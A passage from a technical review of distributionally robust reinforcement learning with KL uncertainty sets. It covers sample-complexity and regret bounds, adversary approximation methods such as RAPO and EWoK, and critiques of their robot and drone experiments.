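The first minimum guards against estimation error and the second against a change of environment. Suppose an action is worth 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the log contains 10 failures in 100 attempts. At 95 percent confidence, the nominal failure probability could be as high as 16.9 percent. A KL adversary with radius 0.1 can raise that to 35.5 percent, so the doubly pessimistic value is 6.45. The plug-in estimate, which allows only for the change of environment, is 7.43.

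Blanchet and colleagues prove that the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ logged trajectories, provided the log covers the states that the optimal robust policy reaches under the models in the ambiguity set. Besides models that use a table of states, their framework covers models that split the state into separate components or represent transitions with kernels or neural networks.

This generality makes the bound for KL sets much larger. *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) quotes the bound for a finite table of states as $S^2C\,H^4e^H/(\delta^2\varepsilon^2)$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $C$ is a coverage coefficient. Shi and Chi's bound for the same setting is $S\,C_{\rm rob}H^5/(p_{\min}\delta^2\varepsilon^2)$. With 100 states, ten steps, $p_{\min}=0.1$ and similar coverage coefficients,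 the first bound is thousands of times larger.

### A set built from one trajectory

The methods above give each row its own ball, and someone has to choose the radius. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead derive the whole ambiguity set from the statistics of a single log. They study long-run average reward and assume the log is one unbroken trajectory of $T$ steps, recorded under a policy that may be unknown.

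Their starting point is large deviations theory, which describes how fast the probability of misleading data falls as the data accumulate. Let $\hat\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the log in which action $a$ was taken in state $s$, and let $\hat P$ be the observed transition frequencies. If the true model is $P$, the probability of such frequencies is roughly $e^{-TD}$, where $D$ is a weighted sum of KL divergences. One part of $D$ concerns the recorded policy, and the adversary can set it to zero by leaving the observed action frequencies alone. The models within distance $\delta$ of the data are then those with

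$$\sum_{s,a}\hat\mu(s,a)\,D\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le\delta.$$

The empirical distribution is the first argument of the divergence, so this is a reversed KL set. It is non-rectangular because all the rows share one budget, and the weights let the adversary change rows with little data more. Suppose $\delta=0.001$ and 20 percent of the recorded repairs failed. The adversary can raise the failure probability to about 23 percent if repairs make up half the log, and to 41 percent if they make up 1 percent of it. The set therefore already includes the caution about sparse data that Shi and Chi add as a penalty.

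Li and colleagues judge an estimator by its "disappointment", the probability that a policy's true average reward is below the estimate. When the estimate is the worst-case reward over their set, disappointment decays like $e^{-\delta T}$. They prove that, asymptotically, no estimator whose disappointment decays at least as fast gives a higher estimate, so theirs is the least conservative with that level of protection. They also prove a corresponding result for choosing the best policy.

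This guarantee is informative only when the log is very long. In the finite-sample bound for Markov chains behind the theory, the exponential is multiplied by a factor of about $T\,(T+1)^{d^2}$, where $d$ is the number of state-action pairs. With four pairs, $T=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.001$, the exponential is about 0.00005 and the factor is about $10^{68}$, so the bound is far above 1. The guarantee also assumes that the deployed policy will face the same transition probabilities that produced the log, so it covers estimation error but not a change of environment.

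Evaluating a policy over a non-rectangular set is NP-hard in general. Li and colleagues therefore approximate the worst case with projected Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient steps so that the search can leave a poor local minimum. This worked well in their tests, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. An outer loop then improves the policy. They state that, if the inner search succeeds, the loop finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ iterations. The loop adapts a 2023 method for discounted problems with arbitrary ambiguity sets. Kitamura and colleagues' 2026 counterexample concerns gradient methods for that class of problems, so the claim about the outer loop needs rechecking.

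### Why live interaction can be exponentially costly

A learner that can act in the training environment can try to fill gaps in its data. Theorists measure its progress by regret, the sum over $K$ episodes of the difference between the best robust value and the robust value of the policy used in that episode. If regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average robust value of the policies used approaches the best robust value.

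*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can be impossible for total variation sets. In its example, the reward is 1 per step in a good state and 0 in a bad state. The learner starts in the good state and never leaves it during training. A total variation adversary can send the learner to the bad state with probability $\delta$, and one of the two actions there is more likely to lead back to the good state. The learner never sees the bad state in training, so it can only guess which action is better, and its regret grows in proportion to $\delta HK$.

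A KL adversary cannot make this move, but Lu and colleagues point out that the problem remains hard if the training environment enters the bad state with a tiny probability such as $2^{-H}$. That version matters for KL too, because with $H=20$ and $\delta=0.1$ the adversary can raise this probability from about one in a million to 1.2 percent.

Learning with a KL uncertainty set can be exponentially slow even when no single transition is rare. Suppose a fair coin is tossed up to 20 times, and the first head ends the episode with a reward of 1. After 20 tails, the learner must pull one of two levers. One gives a reward of 1/2 and the other gives nothing, but the learner does not know which lever gives the reward.

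In training, the learner reaches the levers about once in a million episodes, whatever it does. With a KL radius of 0.5, the adversary can raise the probability of tails to 95.2 percent, so the learner reaches the levers in 37 percent of episodes. Pulling the wrong lever therefore lowers the robust value by 0.19. A learner with a generative model could sample the outcome of each lever directly. Without one, each additional toss doubles the number of episodes needed to learn what the levers do, even though $p_{\min}$ stays at 1/2.

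### Conditions for learning online

For total variation, Lu and colleagues remove the obstacle by assuming that some state has an optimal robust value of zero. The adversary then moves probability to this zero-value state, where the learner's choices make no difference. They prove that the worst-case value equals $1-\delta$ times the worst case over a second set, in which no probability rises by more than a factor of $1/(1-\delta)$. These increases can compound over an episode, but the factor of $1-\delta$ offsets them. Learning then takes about $\min\{H,1/\delta\}\,H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The July 2026 revision of the paper applies this to inventory control, where an absorbing emergency state satisfies the assumption.

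The assumption does not solve the problem of learning with KL uncertainty sets. Adding a state with zero value to the coin example would change nothing, because the KL adversary could not send the learner there.

*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* uses a condition on the supremal visitation ratio, $C_{vr}$, that works for KL, chi-square and total variation. This ratio is the largest factor by which the worst-case model raises the probability of being in any state at any step under any policy. In the coin example it is about 390,000. The ratio has to be moderate for every policy the learner might try, whereas $C_{\rm rob}$ concerns only the optimal robust policy.

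The paper's algorithm estimates the transition frequencies after each episode, computes robust values, and adds a bonus that shrinks as a state-action pair accumulates visits. The bonus steers the learner towards unfamiliar actions, whereas the penalty for logged data steers it away from them because it cannot try them to learn more. Every algorithm has regret at least of order $\sqrt{C_{vr}K}$ on some problem, so the dependence on this ratio is unavoidable. The paper also constructs problems, including some with KL uncertainty sets, in which $C_{vr}=2^{2A}$ and regret is at least of order $2^A\sqrt K$.

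The table gives the leading term of each regret bound, without constants and logarithms.

| Result | Set | Condition | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Total variation | Some state has value zero | $\sqrt{\min\{H,1/\delta\}\,H^2SAK}$ |
| *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* | Total variation | Moderate $C_{vr}$ | $H^2\sqrt{C_{vr}S^3AK}$ |
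| The same paper | KL ball | Moderate $C_{vr}$, known $p_{\min}$ | $\big(1+\frac{H\sqrt S}{\delta p_{\min}}\big)H\sqrt{C_{vr}SAK}$ |
| The same paper | KL penalty $\lambda$ | Moderate $C_{vr}$ | $\big(1+\lambda e^{H/\lambda}\sqrt S\big)H\sqrt{C_{vr}SAK}$ |
| Ghosh and colleagues | KL ball | Positive $p_{\min}$ | $\sqrt{H^4e^{2H^2}SAK/(p_{\min}\delta^2)}$ |

Ghosh and colleagues present their result as avoiding the visitation ratio, but the factor $e^{2H^2}$ in their bound more than offsets that benefit. Regret cannot exceed $HK$, so with only five steps per episode their bound is uninformative until $K$ is well above $10^{21}$. The coin example contradicts their claim that rarely visited states cause no difficulty for KL and chi-square sets. It also rules out their chi-square bound, which grows only polynomially with $H$, because an adversary with a chi-square radius of 1 can make every toss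 tails.

This algorithm performs better in experiments than its theoretical bound suggests. On a gambling problem and a small grid world called Frozen Lake, it had lower robust regret than both a non-robust method and the algorithm based on the visitation ratio. The Frozen Lake episodes lasted 40 or 80 steps, far beyond the range where the bound is informative.

*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) also has an exponential factor, $e^H$, in its KL bound and attributes it to the dual formula. That explanation is doubtful, because later bounds for a generative model use the same formula and avoid the exponential. Online learning does need exponentially many episodes in some KL problems, but this is because the learner cannot reach the states it needs to study.

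For problems too large for a table, *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) gives a KL regret of order $\delta H^2d\sqrt K$ when the values are linear in $d$ features. This formula cannot be right for small radii, because it goes to zero with $\delta$, while even an ordinary MDP has regret of at least order $\sqrt K$ in the worst case.

### Learning after deployment

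All these methods fix the policy before deployment. If the policy can keep learning in the environment where it is used, rare training states matter much less. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) studies the case where an adversary picks one model and keeps it, and a learning policy eventually earns the best possible average reward in every model in the set. Such a policy is optimal for the robust problem, even if the rows are linked, because it eventually does as well as a planner who knew the adversary's choice from the start. Losses during learning don't affect the long-run average, so this result is of little use if an early mistake would be serious.

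## Approximating the adversary with neural networks: methods and measured robustness

Tabular algorithms store at least one number for every state and action. The state of a simulated walking robot consists of about two dozen real numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and almost never repeats exactly. For such problems, reinforcement learning uses one neural network, the policy, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate the value of a state. These networks can replace the tables, but the adversary's problem still requires the distribution of the next state.

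Many physics simulators are deterministic, so the nominal row puts all its probability on one next state, and a KL adversary cannot change that distribution. Modellers have to add randomness before KL robustness has any effect, and the kind they add determines what the policy is protected against.

The dual temperature $\lambda$ is another difficulty. The program has to find it separately for every transition and again after every change to the critic, and each search needs several sampled next states.

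### Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization

Kim and Sreenath get the randomness from an ensemble of $K$ simulators with different physical parameters, such as mass or friction. Each simulator is deterministic, but picking one at random gives a random next state. Their method, Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization (RAPO), builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Each round of training works as follows:

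1. The policy runs in the nominal simulator, and the program records states, actions and rewards.
2. For each recorded state and action, the program draws $m$ next states from the ensemble, and the critic estimates their values.
3. A network called AdvNet predicts $1/\lambda$ from the state and action.
4. A bisection adjusts the prediction to fit the KL budget $\delta$, measured from equal weights on the $m$ samples.
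5. The program computes the robust target
$$y=r+\gamma\Big[-\lambda\log\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m e^{-V(s'_j)/\lambda}-\lambda\delta\Big].$$
6. PPO uses these targets to update the policy and the critic.
7. The program changes how often it will draw from each simulator.

The last step applies exponential tilting to the simulators themselves. Let $h_k$ be the critic's average value for the next states that simulator $k$ produces. The simulator's new weight is proportional to its original weight times $e^{-h_k/\lambda'}$, and a second bisection finds the $\lambda'$ that uses up a second KL budget. Suppose four equally weighted simulators have $h_k$ values of 10, 9, 8 and 5. With a budget of 0.1, their weights become 14, 18, 23 and 45 percent, so the program draws most often from the simulator where the policy does worst.

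If both budgets are zero, RAPO reduces to domain randomisation, the common practice of training across simulators with randomly chosen parameters. Domain randomisation maximises the average return over those simulators, even if the policy does badly in some of them.

Kim and Sreenath write that RAPO's robustness extends beyond the sampled simulators. It does in the sense that the adversary can favour a different simulator at every step, producing trajectories that no single simulator would. But at any one step it can choose only among next states that the ensemble produces, so it cannot make the robot slip on a wet floor if every simulator has a dry one.

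### Whether the temperature network helps

AdvNet is meant to avoid a separate search for $\lambda$ at every transition, but the published pseudocode still runs a bisection for every target. With 16 sampled values, 20 bisection steps take only 320 exponentials, roughly the work of one small neural network layer.

AdvNet's training loss is also hard to reconcile with the dual. The correct temperature maximises the dual value, whereas training minimises the average target plus a penalty for exceeding the KL budget. Minimising the target can therefore increase $\lambda$, and the term $-\lambda\delta$ then lowers the target without limit. The more detailed pseudocode in the appendix omits this term. Without it, minimising the target does produce a harsher tilt, but the target becomes the penalised value instead of the worst-case value (8.31 instead of 7.43 in the earlier two-outcome example).

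*DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a temperature network to maximise the dual value, which is the correct direction. It uses logged data, which usually contain only one next state for each state and action, so it generates more next states with a variational autoencoder, a network that produces random samples resembling its training data. Training took less than 2 percent of the time needed by a version that solved for each $\lambda$ separately, and the resulting policies were about as robust or more so. Because the autoencoder is now the nominal model, the adversary cannot use an outcome that the autoencoder never generates, and may exploit one that it generates wrongly.

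### Moving the agent to the bad outcome

An earlier paper, *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (Wang, Gadot and colleagues, 2023), proposed a simpler method called EWoK. At each step, the simulator generates $N$ possible next states from the current state and action. EWoK samples one with probability proportional to $e^{-V(s')/\lambda}$, and the agent continues from there. Any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can train on the resulting experience.

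RAPO's pseudocode changes only the targets, so the agent still moves through the nominal simulator. EWoK takes the agent to the bad states, where it can learn to recover. This partly addresses the coverage problem that makes learning from nominal data so hard.

EWoK's adversary can only choose among the $N$ sampled outcomes, so $N$ limits how harsh it can be. With $N=10$, an outcome with probability 1 percent appears in only 9.6 percent of batches, so no choice of $\lambda$ can raise its probability above 9.6 percent.

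EWoK's convergence theorem assumes that every state and action has the $\lambda$ that matches its radius. Under that assumption, the error in a policy's value shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ each time the method recomputes the tilt. The theorem does not cover the version used in the experiments, which has one fixed $\lambda$ everywhere. That version does not optimise the penalised objective either, because the agent's reward leaves out the adversary's penalty. As a result, making an outcome better can lower the computed value, which cannot happen under a hard limit or a proper penalty. For example, suppose $\lambda=2$, success has nominal probability 0.9 and failure is worth 0. The expected value under the tilt is 1.54 if success is worth 2, but only 0.57 if success is worth 10.

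Wang, Gadot and colleagues first tested EWoK on a small grid with a cliff, where they could compute the robust solution directly. EWoK learned a similar policy, which kept away from the edge. They then tested it on balancing a pole on a cart and on three tasks for a simulated walker. These simulators are deterministic, so the researchers added random noise to the cart's position or the walker's actions.

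EWoK generally lost less reward than the ordinary algorithms when the noise or the physics changed. On the cart task it also did better than domain randomisation, even though the latter had trained on variations of the parameter being tested. Lowering $\lambda$ improved robustness on the walker tasks, but according to the paper, too low a value makes the policy overcautious. With one of the two underlying algorithms, EWoK increased the time needed to train a walker from five hours to about six.

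### Other adversaries

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains a second network to apply disturbances that reduce the policy's return. This adversary searches directly for harmful forces, so it can find outcomes that are missing from an ensemble. But it has no probability model to limit how often rare events occur. Kim and Sreenath also argue that training two opposing networks is often unstable. EPOpt, another method in their comparison, trains on the sampled simulators in which the policy does worst.

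Some methods with similar names let the adversary change the policy instead of the environment. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary, 2019) puts a KL ball around the policy's action probabilities. The adversary makes bad actions more likely but leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. The method aims to avoid dangerous actions during learning, when value estimates are poor, so the ball shrinks as data accumulate. If the policy is deterministic, the ball contains only that policy and gives no protection, however uncertain the environment is.

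*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) shows that penalties on the policy alone protect only against uncertain rewards. Protection against uncertain transitions needs a further term that depends on the value function, because the harm from a changed transition depends on the value of the state it leads to.

### Results on robots and a drone

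Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on four simulated robots, mainly the two-legged Walker2d. They scaled mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the nominal value. Training covered scales from 0.8 to 1.2. On Walker2d, RAPO's returns were close to PPO's within the training range. Outside that range, they were higher than those of PPO, domain randomisation, RARL and EPOpt. Results were similar on the other three robots, though the differences were smaller on the four-legged Ant.

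They also trained a quadrotor drone to carry a payload on a cable along a set path. In training, the payload weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to half a metre long. The harder test used a 0.5 kg payload, heavier than the 0.28 kg drone, with a one-metre cable and disturbances up to twice as strong.

| Method | Error in familiar conditions | Error in the harder test | Crashes in the harder test |
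|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

The difference in tracking error is large, and leaving crashed flights out of the average favours the methods that crash more. The crash rates are weaker evidence. Zero crashes in 20 flights is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 percent, so it does not clearly separate RAPO from domain randomisation. The paper also gives the number of flights as 20, which cannot produce rates of 12 or 16 percent.

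Every method in the comparison received the same amount of recorded experience, but RAPO also runs the whole ensemble from each recorded state and action, which adds 16 simulated steps per transition with 16 simulators. Some of its advantage may come from this extra simulation. Giving domain randomisation the same total number of steps would test that.

In the ablations, removing either AdvNet or the reweighting of simulators made the policy less robust, and removing both caused the steepest decline outside the training range. The result for AdvNet is hard to interpret because the main text and the appendix describe the version without it differently. According to the main text, that version found $\lambda$ by a search with a limited number of iterations. Its worse result would then suggest that the search stopped too early, since a complete search finds the quantity that AdvNet approximates.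 According to the appendix, that version reweights simulators but does not tilt individual transitions, which would explain the decline more easily.

Cui and colleagues tested their method on five control tasks. When the engine power of a simulated lunar lander changed by 20 percent, their method scored 240 and every alternative scored below 180. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it kept a score above 6,300 as the damping of a joint changed, while the ordinary algorithm fell below 5,950, a difference of about 6 percent. They also report a score 9.8 times the ordinary algorithm's when the lander's engines lost 30 percent of their power. That ratio is not very informative, because lander scores can be negative and the ratio becomes large when the lower score is near zero.

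### Which guarantees carry over

Kim and Sreenath prove that the robust Bellman update is still a contraction if a fixed but inaccurate rule supplies the temperatures. The proof covers exact updates at every state, so it does not show that training with a critic network converges. A critic fits its targets on the states in the data, and it can have large errors at rare states even if it fits well on average.

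The rare states matter here. The improvement from one policy to another is at least the average of the old policy's robust advantages over the states that the new policy visits under its own worst-case model. (An advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average.) Kim and Sreenath state this as an equality, but their proof mixes the two policies' worst-case models. The lower bound is enough to justify the approach. But RAPO's training states come from the nominal simulator, not from the new policy's worst-case model.

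Kim and Sreenath show that using a finite ensemble of $K$ simulators adds an error to the dual value that shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$. They state the same rate for the temperature that reweights the simulators, but their argument yields only $K^{-1/4}$. In their experiments, increasing $K$ from 4 to 16 raised the normalised return from 0.65 to 0.73 on Walker2d and from 0.50 to 0.62 on Ant. Increasing $K$ further to 32 changed these scores by at most 0.02.

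RAPO's target is also a plug-in estimate, so it tends to be too optimistic when $m$ is small. More simulators and more samples bring the result closer to the robust solution for the range of physics the modeller chose, but they do not correct a range that excludes the real robot's physics.

### Whether the tests measure the worst case

A test with a heavier leg or a longer cable measures performance in one chosen environment. Good scores at eleven mass settings do not establish the robust value, because the ambiguity set also includes models whose perturbations vary from state to state.

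Many of the tests also lie outside the uncertainty set. In a deterministic simulator, halving a robot's mass usually produces a next state that no simulator in the training ensemble produces, so the KL divergence of the perturbed transition distribution from the nominal one is infinite. RAPO's success at that setting is evidence that the policy generalises, but the KL guarantee does not explain it.

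EWoK's noise tests show a similar mismatch. The walker's action noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, and the tests shifted its mean by up to 0.3. The largest shift gives a KL divergence of $0.3^2/(2\times0.2^2)\approx1.1$ for one component of the action, or about 6.8 if all six components shift independently. Resampling from ten draws can produce a divergence of at most $\log 10\approx2.3$. Wang, Gadot and colleagues acknowledge that their test perturbations do not satisfy the assumptions of a KL set.

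Kim and Sreenath note that keeping the physics fixed for a whole episode does not match the independent choices of a rectangular adversary. Their drone tests come closer to this adversary because random forces also act at every step. A more direct test would fix the trained policy and train an adversary to choose the worst tilt of the transition distribution at each step within the KL budget. The return under that adversary would be an upper bound on the policy's robust value.

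### How much nominal performance is lost

For rewards between 0 and 1, Kim and Sreenath prove that a policy's robust value is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

below its nominal value. The same expression limits how much nominal return the optimal robust policy gives up. Its nominal return is at least its robust value, which is at least the robust value of the ordinary optimal policy, and the bound applies to that policy too. But at $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$ the limit is about 1,400, while no return can exceed 100, so only experiments can show the actual cost.

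The effect of robust training on nominal performance varies by task. RAPO's drone had an error of 7.6 cm in familiar conditions, against 7.5 cm for PPO, and the two methods performed similarly on Walker2d at nominal settings. On the running task, EWoK's walker received less reward than the ordinary algorithm in the unchanged environment, but more once the noise shifted.

The choice of radius has a large effect on performance. In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025) trained a one-legged hopping robot with several fixed KL radii. Policies trained with small radii performed poorly under perturbation, and those trained with large radii were too cautious to perform well. They therefore start with a small radius and increase it during training, more slowly when the average $\lambda$ is high, meaning that a larger radius would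 reduce the worst-case return more. Across their tasks, return under perturbation was on average 24.1 percent higher than with the alternatives they tried. However, because their update rule balances this reduction against the distance from the target radius, the radius settles below the target whenever the average $\lambda$ is positive. The final policy is then trained against a weaker adversary than the user specified.
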